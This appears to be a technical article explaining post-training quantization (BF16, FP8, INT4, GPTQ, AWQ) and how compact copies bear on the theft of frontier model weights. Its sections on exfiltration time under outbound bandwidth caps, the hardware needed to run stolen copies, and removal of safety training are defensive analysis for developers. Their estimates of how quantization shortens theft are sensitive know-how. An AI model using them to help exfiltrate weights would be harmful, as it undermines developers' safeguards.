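# Post-training quantization of frontier models and the security of compact weight copies

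## Model weights, number formats and the size of a copy

Post-training quantization shrinks a finished AI model by storing each of its learned numbers in fewer bits. The result is a complete, working copy, usually a quarter to half the size of the original. Developers routinely make these copies because they cost less to run. The copies also matter for security, because a smaller file takes less time to steal over a slow connection and less hardware to use.

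A large language model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, and after that they stay fixed. When a user sends a request, software turns the text into numbers and multiplies those by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The architecture, which is the plan of the layers and their connections, takes up very little space by comparison.

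The weights are also expensive to produce. A study of weight security by the research institute RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model from scratch would take that money, plus the training data and research know-how, whereas someone who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND expects the architecture to be harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers must know it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

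A developer cannot supervise how a stolen copy of its model is used. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can screen requests, suspend accounts and repair weaknesses once someone finds them, but it can do none of this for a stolen copy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in May 2025 that a compromise of the weights could let people use its models "without deployment protections". A stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the new holder can remove that training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that the company gave away deliberately, acknowledges that determined attackers could do this and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. The same is true after a theft. Before the release, OpenAI tested the risk by fine-tuning the larger model for misuse in biology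 and cybersecurity, and concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. A company that never meant to publish its model may have no such finding.

### Why developers quantize

Memory is the first constraint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, counts two bytes per parameter for 16-bit weights, so a model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 GB. That is too large for a single H100, a widely used GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models) with 80 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, the same model occupies about 35 GB and easily fits.

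The size of the weights also limits speed. To produce each token, the GPU must read all the weights from memory, and it does so little arithmetic on each byte that its processing units are idle most of the time. The handbook therefore estimates the token rate by dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights. An older A100 GPU reads 2 TB per second, which gives about 14 tokens per second for the 140 GB model with a single user. At 35 GB, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 57. Real gains are smaller, partly because the GPU must convert the compact numbers back before using them, and partly because a busy server uses each reading of the weights for many users at once.

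Moving less data also uses less electricity. In *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) attribute most of the energy a running network uses to moving data and to multiplying and adding it. They write that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, provided the hardware also handles the intermediate results at 8 bits.

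People often quantize a model simply to fit it on the machines they have. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit copies of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, because higher-precision copies would not fit in the available GPU memory. Other people had already published the 4-bit copies. Jørgensen (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Language Models*, counted more than 1.5 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025 and noted that a large part of them were quantized versions.

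### Number formats

Most large models come out of training in BF16, which *ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on speeding up training, describes as the most common format for the purpose. A BF16 number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and seven hold the digits after the leading 1, the mantissa:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

The exponent sets how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa sets how finely the format can distinguish neighboring values. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, so it stores a weight of 0.33 as 0.3301, the nearest value available. The older FP16 format has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, so it is more precise but covers a narrower range. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), by researchers at Intel and Facebook, explains that developers prefer BF16 because it has the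 same range as the earlier 32-bit format, which let them switch without retuning their training runs. Both formats take two bytes per weight, and the resulting 16-bit file is the original from which quantization usually starts.

FP8 uses the same sign, exponent and mantissa structure as the 16-bit floating-point formats but takes half the space. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed two versions. E4M3, which they recommend for weights, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. It represents values up to 448 and rounds 0.33 to 0.34375. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits. It represents values up to 57,344, which suits the wider range of numbers that arise during training.

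Because FP8 has a narrower range, values that are too large are capped at its maximum and values that are too small become zero, so the conversion software first multiplies each block of numbers by a scaling factor that brings the largest one close to that maximum. When Micikevicius and colleagues skipped this scaling on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and converted more of its internal values to FP8 than is usual, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 10.19 to 12.59.

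A 4-bit integer, or INT4, has no exponent. Four bits allow sixteen codes, the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and many schemes use only −7 to 7 so that the range is the same on both sides of zero. Most weights are small fractions, and rounding them directly to whole numbers would turn nearly all of them into zero. Quantization schemes therefore first divide the weights by a small number, called the scale, to spread them across the available codes.

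### Rounding with a shared scale

The simplest method takes a group of weights and finds the one farthest from zero. Jørgensen gives the scale for codes of n bits as

scale = largest absolute weight / (2^(n−1) − 1)

which for four bits means dividing by 7. The software then divides every weight in the group by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores that number as the code. To use the model, it multiplies each code by the scale again.

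Take four weights: 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.07. The largest in absolute terms is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1.

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Code | Decoded value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |

Nagel and colleagues point out that rounding moves a value by at most half a step, which is 0.05 here. That is still a large change for a small weight. Rounding 0.07 to 0.1, for example, increases it by more than 40 percent. The original values also can't be recovered from the file, because the weights 0.12 and 0.07 are now both stored as the code 1.

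A model can tolerate these rounding errors because it never uses a weight alone. Each layer adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If all four inputs in the example equal 1, the original weights sum to −0.18 and the decoded ones to −0.20. The individual errors total 0.08, ignoring their signs, but the sum is off by only 0.02. Whether errors cancel well enough across a whole model has to be measured, and tests on large models mostly find that four-bit versions keep their abilities.

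A single extreme weight can make quantization much less accurate for the other weights that share its scale. If −0.70 were changed to −7.0, the scale would become 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Having fewer weights share each scale limits how many an outlier can affect. In an 8-bit example from Jørgensen, the scale for a whole block of weights is 0.0184, but a separate scale for one part of the block is 0.0070, so the steps in that part are less than half as wide.

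Every extra scale takes up space, however. One 16-bit scale per 128 weights, a common choice, adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits per weight. Some schemes also store an offset for groups whose values do not center on zero, and an 8-bit offset raises Jørgensen's count to 0.1875 bits. Smaller groups with more precise scales add more. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a method for fine-tuning 4-bit models, calculates that a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Its method quantizes the scales as well, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits.

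A model can be quantized after training or during it. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model with little or no further training, and in the simplest cases needs no data. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the model is being trained so that the final weights tolerate it, but this requires additional training and a developer's equipment.

### The size of the file

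Once the bits per parameter are known, overhead included, the size of a copy follows:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight and 1 TB at 8 bits. At 4 bits, with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, the average is 4.125 bits per weight and the file is about 516 GB.

The formula closely predicts the file size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI stores about 114.7 billion of them at 4.25 bits each, which comes to 60.9 GB. If the remaining 2.1 billion stay at 16 bits, they add 4.2 GB. The total is 65.2 GB, or 60.7 GiB in the binary units OpenAI uses, and OpenAI lists the file at 60.8 GiB.

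Files labeled "4-bit" are usually somewhat larger than the label implies, because engineers tend to leave the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. In the Kimi K2 copy that *Reading Between the Dots* used, the attention layers (which relate each token to the ones before it) and several other components remain at 16 bits. Even so, Red Hat's page for that copy, *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), lists a disk-space saving of about 75 percent.

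One trillion parameters is a reasonable round estimate for a model near the frontier, though it may be low. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion. It also reports a score of 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 92.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August, NVIDIA (2026) published a converted copy of Kimi K3 that takes up about 1.6 TB, or roughly 4.6 bits per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 5.6 TB.

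Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 have a mixture-of-experts design, so their total size can be confused with the much smaller number of parameters they use for each token. Most layers in such a model contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's paper on the earlier model, reports one trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active for any single token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time.

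Anyone running a mixture-of-experts model has to keep all of its experts available, even though only 3 or 4 percent of the parameters are active for each token. The router makes a separate choice for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer, so a page of text will draw on experts throughout the model. The size formula therefore uses the total parameter count. The active count mainly affects speed, since the GPU reads only the experts that the router has picked. RAND cautions defenders, however, that a quarter of such a model's weights might already provide dangerous capabilities, even if the copy is far from faithful.

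### Transfer time, with and without a cap

The time a copy needs to cross a connection is its size divided by the transfer rate. File sizes are in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, so the calculation needs a factor of 8:

seconds = size in bytes × 8 / bits per second

The table applies this to the one-trillion-parameter model, assuming a steady connection. The 8-bit row leaves out the small overhead for scales, and the last column counts the 80 GB GPUs needed to hold the weights alone.

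| Copy | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 185 days | 25 |
| 8-bit copy | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 93 days | 13 |
| 4-bit copy | 516 GB | 7 minutes | 48 days | 7 |

The 4-bit copy transfers just under four times as fast as the original at either speed, but the time saved matters more at the slower one. At 10 Gbit/s, a rate that data-center equipment handles easily, quantization saves a thief 20 minutes. That probably matters only if the security team needs between 7 and 27 minutes to detect and stop a transfer. At 1 Mbit/s, quantization saves 137 days, during which a company might carry out several audits and replace its access credentials, any of which could expose an intruder.

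Quantization makes even less difference to physical theft than to theft over a fast connection. Portable drives of 2 TB and more fit in a pocket, so the 16-bit original and the 4-bit copy are about equally easy to carry out of a building. The useful precaution is to keep storage devices away from the machines.

Quantization therefore changes little where data can leave freely and a great deal where the developer caps outbound traffic. Such a cap uses the size of the weights as a defense, which is how Anthropic described its own early version in 2025. But a cap delays theft only for as long as the smallest useful copy takes to transfer, so RAND advises developers to assume 4-bit weights when they set one. For the 4-bit copy to take the 185 days that the original would have taken, the developer must lower the cap from 1 Mbit/s to about 0.26 Mbit/s. The lower cap is simple to calculate, but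 it is harder to tell whether the company's legitimate traffic would still fit under it.

### Fewer GPUs at the other end

A thief also needs hardware to run the stolen model, and a smaller copy needs less of it, however it was stolen. Storing the one-trillion-parameter model's weights in GPU memory takes 25 H100s at 16 bits and 7 at 4 bits. With the newer B200, which has 192 GB of memory, the numbers fall to 11 and 3. These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling.

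The practical difference is larger than the ratio implies. Servers for this kind of work commonly hold eight GPUs. The 4-bit copy fits in one such server, while the original needs four connected by a fast network, which is more expensive and takes more skill to operate. Red Hat's sample instructions for its Kimi K2 copy specify eight GPUs, and NVIDIA tested its much larger Kimi K3 copy on eight B300 GPUs. The smaller gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80 GB GPU, while a 16-bit version would need three.

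Outbound caps don't raise the hardware cost of running a stolen model. Someone who has taken the 16-bit original can quantize it later and end up with the same modest hardware bill.

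## GPTQ: four-bit weights with error correction

Plain rounding handles each weight separately, so whether the errors in a layer cancel is largely luck. GPTQ, introduced by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), rounds the weights one after another and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for each error. It became one of the standard ways to make a 4-bit copy. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) still lists it, along with the newer AWQ, as widely used for serving language models. Some papers call the method OPTQ, after the title of the conference version (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2023).

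### What GPTQ minimizes

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. Each layer has a matrix W, with one row for every output it computes and one column for every input it receives. Before quantizing, the software runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and records the numbers that reach the layer. These form a second matrix, X, with one column per token, and the layer's outputs on the sample are the product WX. GPTQ then looks for low-bit weights Ŵ that reproduce those outputs as closely as possible:

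minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖²

The expression is the sum of the squared differences over all outputs and tokens. Keeping the outputs close does not require keeping every weight close to its original value. A weight whose input is almost always zero can change a lot with little effect on the outputs, and errors in two weights can offset each other if their inputs tend to rise and fall together.

GPTQ gets this information from a matrix called the Hessian:

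H = 2XXᵀ

Each diagonal entry of H is twice the sum of one input's squared values, so it is large for inputs with large magnitudes. Each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two inputs vary together. H depends only on the inputs, so every row of the layer's weight matrix can use the same H.

The procedure for one layer runs as follows:

1. Compute H from the calibration inputs, add a small constant to its diagonal (Frantar and colleagues use 1 percent of the average diagonal value) and invert it.
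2. Round the first column of W to the nearest codes, using scales as in plain rounding.
3. In each row, take the rounding error of the weight w_q and change the row's weights by

   −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × column q of H⁻¹

4. Drop the finished column from the calculation and round the next one, which now includes the corrections. Continue in the same fixed order to the last column.

The formula in step 3 sets w_q to its rounded value and adjusts the weights not yet rounded by the amounts that best restore the layer's output. It can't correct errors in the last column, because no weights remain to adjust.

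### A two-weight example

This example reuses the weights 0.33 and 0.12 and the scale of 0.1 from the earlier rounding example, with a calibration sample of two tokens. The inputs are 1 and 1 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. Without the small constant from step 1, H has the rows (10, 6) and (6, 4), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5).

GPTQ rounds the first weight from 0.33 to 0.3, an error of 0.03. The correction to the second weight is −0.03/1 × (−1.5), or +0.045, which raises it from 0.12 to 0.165. The second weight therefore rounds to 0.2, whereas plain rounding would have given 0.1.

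| Inputs | Original output | Plain rounding (0.3, 0.1) | GPTQ (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Total squared error | | 0.0089 | 0.0029 |

GPTQ leaves the second weight four times as far from its original value as plain rounding does, but it reduces the squared error in the output by two-thirds.

The order in which GPTQ rounds the weights matters here. If it started with 0.12, it would correct the other weight by only 0.012, from 0.33 to 0.342. That weight would still round to 0.3, so the result would be the same as plain rounding. GPTQ has an optional setting, act-order, that starts with the columns that have the largest diagonal entries in H, and in this example it would pick the better order. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*,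 report that act-order consistently improves accuracy but slows the finished model by 10 to 20 percent, because the software must rearrange columns as it runs. They avoid the slowdown by fixing the scales first, reordering the columns only while GPTQ works, and then restoring their original order.

### Making it fast enough for large models

GPTQ takes its correction formula from the Optimal Brain Quantizer, a method in *Optimal Brain Compression* (2022). That method treats each row of a weight matrix separately and, at each step, rounds the weight that adds the least error. Frantar and colleagues say it takes about an hour on an image model with 25 million parameters. Its running time grows with the number of rows times the cube of the number of columns, so it is too slow for a model thousands of times larger.

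GPTQ avoids most of that work by quantizing the weights in every row in the same order, so the software can update H⁻¹ once per column instead of once per weight. This reduces the work by a factor equal to the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, or about 10,000 for a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix. Frantar and colleagues found that using a fixed order reduces accuracy only slightly in large layers. They suggest this is probably because the older method leaves the weights that are hardest to quantize until the end, when few other weights can still be adjusted to compensate.

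GPTQ batches its updates to reduce memory traffic. Updating the whole matrix after every column takes very little arithmetic per number, so the GPU spends its time fetching data. But a column's rounding depends only on the corrections to that column, so corrections to distant columns can be applied later. GPTQ works through 128 columns at a time, applies corrections within that batch, and updates the rest of the matrix once at the end of each batch. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but quantizing very large models is about ten times faster.

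The last change is to use a Cholesky factorization to calculate every row of H⁻¹ that GPTQ will need in one step at the start. This factorization writes a matrix as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. Updating H⁻¹ repeatedly builds up small numerical errors, which can eventually push the corrections in the wrong direction and ruin a layer. Frantar and colleagues found that this almost certainly happens in at least a few layers once a model exceeds a few billion parameters. The Cholesky method is stable, and it is also faster because GPU makers supply well-tuned software for it.

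Small numerical details still affect the quantized model's accuracy. In March 2026, Red Hat changed how the open-source tool LLM Compressor averages H over the calibration samples (Red Hat, 2026). The change usually moved individual entries of H by less than 0.001 percent, but it raised the quantized Llama 3 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from about 67 to 71 percent. The gain was so large that the developers first suspected a bug.

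### The 2022 experiments

Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on two families of open models, OPT and BLOOM, whose largest members have 175 and 176 billion parameters. They write that earlier post-training methods had kept models of this size accurate only at 8 bits. The calibration data was 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in all, drawn at random from C4, a collection of crawled web pages. They did all the quantizing on a single A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, which took 21 minutes for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, 4.2 hours for OPT-175B and 3.8 hours for BLOOM-176B.

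The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Lower is better.

| Weights | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 8.34 | 8.11 |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 8.37 | 8.21 |
| 3-bit, plain rounding | 7,300 | 571 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 8.68 | 8.64 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ, one scale per 128 weights | 8.45 | 8.26 |

At 4 bits, GPTQ's benefit over plain rounding depended on the model. Plain rounding made OPT-175B worse than the unquantized 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 10.13, whereas BLOOM-176B lost little with either method. At 3 bits, both models remained usable with GPTQ but not with plain rounding. All results except those in the table's last row use one scale for each entire row of weights, which is coarser than current practice and puts plain rounding at a disadvantage.

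Quantization generally degraded smaller models more. The perplexity of the 125-million-parameter OPT rose from 27.65 to 31.12 at 4 bits and to 53.85 at 3 bits. Models can also get worse at particular tasks with little change in perplexity. The 4-bit OPT-175B came within 0.03 of the original's perplexity, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 71.0 to 68.7 percent. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rose slightly.

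The 3-bit OPT-175B took up about 63 GB and ran on one A100, while the 16-bit version needed five. The 3-bit version also generated tokens about 3.25 times as fast.

### GPTQ as a lattice problem

For almost three years, nobody had a good explanation of why GPTQ works so well across a layer when it corrects one column at a time. In 2025 two groups independently proved that GPTQ is the same as a procedure mathematicians had known since 1986. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) published first, in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, and Birnick (2025) soon after published a shorter proof in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*.

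Both proofs treat the outputs as points in space. In the two-weight example, any pair of codes gives two outputs, one per token, which mark a point on a plane. The points for all possible pairs form a regular grid, or lattice. The original weights give the point (0.45, 0.78), which lies between grid points, and quantizing well means finding the grid point closest to it. With thousands of weights, the space has thousands of dimensions, and no known algorithm can find the closest point in a reasonable time.

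László Babai's nearest-plane algorithm finds a good approximation. It divides the lattice into parallel planes, picks the plane nearest to the target, moves the target to the nearest point on that plane, and repeats the process within it. In the example, the planes are lines. Rounding 0.33 to 0.3 selects the line on which the first code is 3, and the correction from 0.12 to 0.165 moves the target to the nearest point on that line. Chen and colleagues show that GPTQ and Babai's algorithm give identical results when both process the columns in the same order.

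GPTQ therefore inherits Babai's guarantee. For one row of weights,

squared output error ≤ ¼ × Σ (scale_j² × d_j)

where d_j is the part of input j's squared values that the inputs later in the order cannot reproduce. In the example, the first input's squared values add up to 5, of which the second input can account for 4.5, leaving 0.5. The second input comes last, so all of its total of 2 counts. The limit is ¼ × 0.01 × 2.5, or 0.00625. GPTQ's error of 0.0029 is below it, and plain rounding's 0.0089 is above it. In the opposite order the limit rises to 0.013, which is why starting with the strong inputs tends to help.

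The guarantee fails if a correction pushes a weight past the largest available code, because the software must then clip the weight, as the original GPTQ does. Chen and colleagues designed a version that allows codes of any size and saves space with Huffman coding, which gives more common codes shorter bit strings.

The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time, and a model has dozens. GPTQ partly allows for this by collecting each layer's inputs from the part of the model it has already quantized. Qronos, a newer method, uses the same inputs but tries to match the layer's outputs in the original model, which lets it correct errors from earlier layers. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) derives tighter error limits for Qronos than for GPTQ and attributes the difference to this correction.

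Trained models also seem to offset some quantization error without explicit correction. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* compared quantized and original models layer by layer and found that the error each layer adds tends to partly cancel the error it inherits. The effect appeared in several model families, including a mixture-of-experts model. Comparisons with randomly initialized models suggest that it comes largely from training.

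### Where GPTQ stands now

GPTQ is still a normal choice at 4 bits, but newer methods clearly beat it at 3 bits and below. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with a perplexity of 9.73 before quantization. The figures for plain rounding and both forms of GPTQ come from Chen and colleagues.

| Method | 4.125 bits | 3.125 bits | 2.125 bits |
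|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 10.30 | 16.30 | 20 billion |
| GPTQ | 10.10 | 12.77 | 57.51 |
| GPTQ with Huffman coding | 9.81 | 10.34 | 13.97 |
| WaterSIC | 9.79 | 10.03 | 11.37 |

Lifar and colleagues propose WaterSIC, which uses the same procedure as GPTQ but gives each column its own step size, with finer steps for inputs that can't be predicted from the others. They prove that it stays within about a quarter of a bit per weight of the theoretical minimum, whereas GPTQ can exceed that minimum by any amount on an unfavorable layer. Such layers may be less of a problem in practice. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (2026) finds that GPTQ comes close to the optimum at higher bit rates if the software first applies a random rotation, which mixes the inputs so that none stands out.

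In the table, WaterSIC at 3.125 bits has a slightly lower perplexity than GPTQ at 4.125 bits, so the better algorithm makes the file about a quarter smaller with no loss of quality. A cap on outbound data that assumes 4-bit weights would then be too high. However, the evidence so far comes from small and medium-sized models, and Lifar and colleagues did not measure how fast the compressed weights can be decoded, which matters for serving users but doesn't change the size of the file.

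Newer number formats have also narrowed GPTQ's lead over plain rounding. Recent NVIDIA chips work directly with two 4-bit floating-point formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, which share a scale among only 16 or 32 values, and such small groups already limit much of the damage from outliers. Egiazarian and colleagues quantized both the weights and the intermediate values of Llama 3.1 8B. In NVFP4, plain rounding kept 94.7 percent of the original's average test score and GPTQ kept 95.9 percent. In 4-bit integers with groups of 32, the two were nearly equal, at 92.6 and 92.8 percent. The gap was wider in MXFP4, which has coarser scales. Plain rounding kept 87.8 percent there, GPTQ kept 89.5 percent, and a version of GPTQ that the researchers adapted to the format kept 93.3 percent.

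GPTQ is still a standard point of comparison. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (November 2026) tests it alongside Qronos and plain rounding, and LLM Compressor added GPTQ support for both 4-bit floating-point formats in March.

### What a quantization job needs and what it produces

A GPTQ job must read every weight in the model, but it never needs the whole model in GPU memory. Frantar and colleagues loaded one block of six layers at a time, quantized it, ran the calibration data through the quantized block, and moved on to the next. This let a single 80 GB GPU process a model that needed five to run. The approach is now routine. According to *Sequential Onloading*, documentation from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, LLM Compressor works this way by default whenever a job uses calibration data.

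The hardware requirements are therefore modest even for large models. vLLM's *Memory requirements for LLM Compressor* estimates that quantizing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model which it lists at 684 billion parameters, takes about 45 GB of GPU memory, half for one layer and half for that layer's Hessians. The model's weights, 1,368 GB at 16 bits, otherwise stay in ordinary memory. If ordinary memory is too small, the software can read them from disk as needed. Red Hat recommends this feature for compressing models of 70 billion parameters or more on consumer hardware.

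Using more GPUs mainly saves time. Red Hat quantized a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 3.9 hours on one GPU and in about an hour on four. *MoE-Quant*, software from IST-DASLab, the research group behind GPTQ, quantizes DeepSeek-R1 in two hours on a server with eight H100s, or 16 GPU-hours. If the time grows in proportion to the parameter count, a one-trillion-parameter model would take about 24 GPU-hours, or three hours on the same server.

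The calibration data isn't much of an obstacle either. The DeepSeek-R1 job used 512 passages of up to 4,096 tokens from public datasets, roughly 2 million tokens at most. The original GPTQ experiments used an eighth as much, taken from random web pages. Yang, Ma and colleagues point out in *AlphaQ* that outsiders don't have the training data of frontier mixture-of-experts models, so their calibration text is only a substitute and may misrepresent which experts matter. This could lower the quality of a copy, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from making one.

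Mixture-of-experts models need more text because each expert processes only a share of the tokens. With 16 of Kimi K3's 896 experts active at a time, 262,000 tokens would give each expert fewer than 5,000 on average, and rarely used experts far fewer. When an expert has fewer tokens than inputs, H has no inverse until the software adds the small constant to its diagonal. Birnick shows that a larger constant brings the result closer to plain rounding, so GPTQ gradually loses its advantage as the number of tokens falls.

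The job ends by writing a complete model that standard software can load. For DeepSeek-R1, the output is 325 to 346 GB, depending on which layers the user quantizes, compared with more than 1.3 TB at 16 bits. The original files remain, so the developer now has two sets of weights to protect. Some jobs also save finished parts as they run. The card for *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 G128 GPTQ iMatrix*, on FriendliAI's site, describes a 9.4-hour run on a single B200 that wrote each layer to disk as it finished. If such a job stops halfway, it can leave a large part of a compact copy on disk.

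Anyone allowed to run a GPTQ job, with ordinary permission to read the weights and save files, can make a compact copy of the model. They don't need the training data or a large cluster, and they don't need special knowledge of the method because the tools are free and documented. To limit this, a developer has to control who runs the job and where its output can go.

Blocking GPTQ alone would achieve little. Plain rounding needs no calibration data and uses about half as much GPU memory, and on Qwen3-8B at about 4 bits it came within 0.2 of GPTQ's perplexity. The choice of method matters more at 3 bits, where plain rounding badly damages most of the models tested here but error correction can still produce a useful copy.

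## AWQ: four-bit weights that protect the important channels

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, makes rounding errors smaller where they would do the most damage, whereas GPTQ compensates for errors after making them. Lin, Tang and colleagues (*AWQ*, 2023) designed it to run language models on laptops and other small devices, but large serving systems such as vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM have adopted it too.

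### Which weights matter most

A channel is one column of a layer's weight matrix, containing all the weights that multiply the same input. These inputs, called activations, are consistently much larger in a few channels than in the rest. A weight's rounding error is multiplied by the activation, so the same error changes the layer's output ten times as much in a channel whose activations are ten times as large.

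To test how much this matters, Lin and colleagues rounded three OPT models to 3 bits, with one scale per 128 weights, but left 1 percent of the channels at 16 bits. They chose those channels by activation size, by weight size, or at random. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

| Weights | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 14.62 | 10.86 | 10.13 |
| 3-bit, plain rounding | 119.00 | 23.54 | 46.04 |
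| 1% kept, largest activations | 16.91 | 11.39 | 10.43 |
| 1% kept, largest weights | 98.55 | 22.37 | 48.96 |
| 1% kept, random | 109.38 | 24.23 | 42.00 |

Leaving the channels with the largest activations unquantized prevented most of the damage. On OPT-6.7B, doing this for just 0.1 percent of channels brought perplexity down to 11.58. Choosing channels by weight size, a common measure of importance, worked barely better than choosing at random, and on OPT-13B it worked worse.

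But OPT at 3 bits is an extreme case. The same rounding raises the perplexity of Llama 2 7B only from 5.47 to 6.66, which leaves much less damage for AWQ to remove.

### Scaling instead of a second format

Leaving 1 percent of a 4-bit model at 16 bits would add only about 0.12 bits per weight. The difficulty is speed, because a layer that mixes two formats is awkward for a GPU to process. AWQ gets nearly the same protection with every weight in the same low-bit format. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights in an important channel by a number s greater than 1, and it divides the matching activations by s. Without rounding, the two steps would cancel exactly:

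(w × s) × (x / s) = w × x

With rounding, the channel's output error becomes

error = scale × distance to the nearest code × x / s

The distance to the nearest code averages about a quarter of a step, whether or not the weight has been multiplied. If the group's scale stays the same, the expected error therefore shrinks by a factor of s. The scale grows only if the multiplied weight becomes the largest in its group, and then all the other weights in the group get coarser steps.

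The weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.07 from the first rounding example share a scale of 0.1. Here we assume the last weight has an activation of 8 and each of the others has an activation of 1.

| s for the last channel | Group's scale | Last channel's product (exact: 0.56) | Output (exact: 0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain rounding) | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

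With plain rounding, the activation of 8 turns the last weight's error of 0.03 into an output error of 0.24. With s = 4, the weight becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3, so it is 7 percent too large instead of 43 percent. The activation is now 2, so the output error is 0.04.

With s = 40, the weight becomes 2.8 and raises the scale to 0.4. The last channel now has no error, but 0.12 rounds to zero, −0.70 to −0.80 and 0.33 to 0.40, which puts the output off by 0.15. In this group, the harm begins once s passes 10, because the multiplied weight then exceeds 0.70.

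Real models behave similarly. When Lin and colleagues multiplied the most important 1 percent of channels in the 3-bit OPT-6.7B by s = 2, perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.92, close to the 11.39 they got by keeping those channels at 16 bits. With s = 4, perplexity was higher, at 12.36. The larger multiplier changed the scale in 21 percent of groups, compared with 8 percent for s = 2.

### Choosing s for each channel

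The finished method has no cutoff between important and unimportant channels. Each channel gets its own multiplier:

s = s_X^α

Here s_X is the average size of the channel's activations on the calibration data, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the protection. When s_X is 16, s is 1 for α = 0, 4 for α = 0.5 and 16 for α = 1.

The software tries about 20 values of α for a layer and keeps the one that gives the smallest output error:

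‖Q(W · diag(s)) · diag(s)⁻¹ · X − WX‖

Q stands for rounding, and diag(s) applies each channel's multiplier. GPTQ also compares outputs this way, but it does so to adjust individual weights, whereas AWQ searches for a single number. Lin and colleagues chose a grid search because rounding has no usable gradient and the approximations they tried were unstable. They also clip the largest weights where this reduces the error.

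Some descriptions of AWQ use a slightly different formula. The one in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) also divides by the channel's average weight size raised to the power 1 − α, which gives more protection to channels with small weights.

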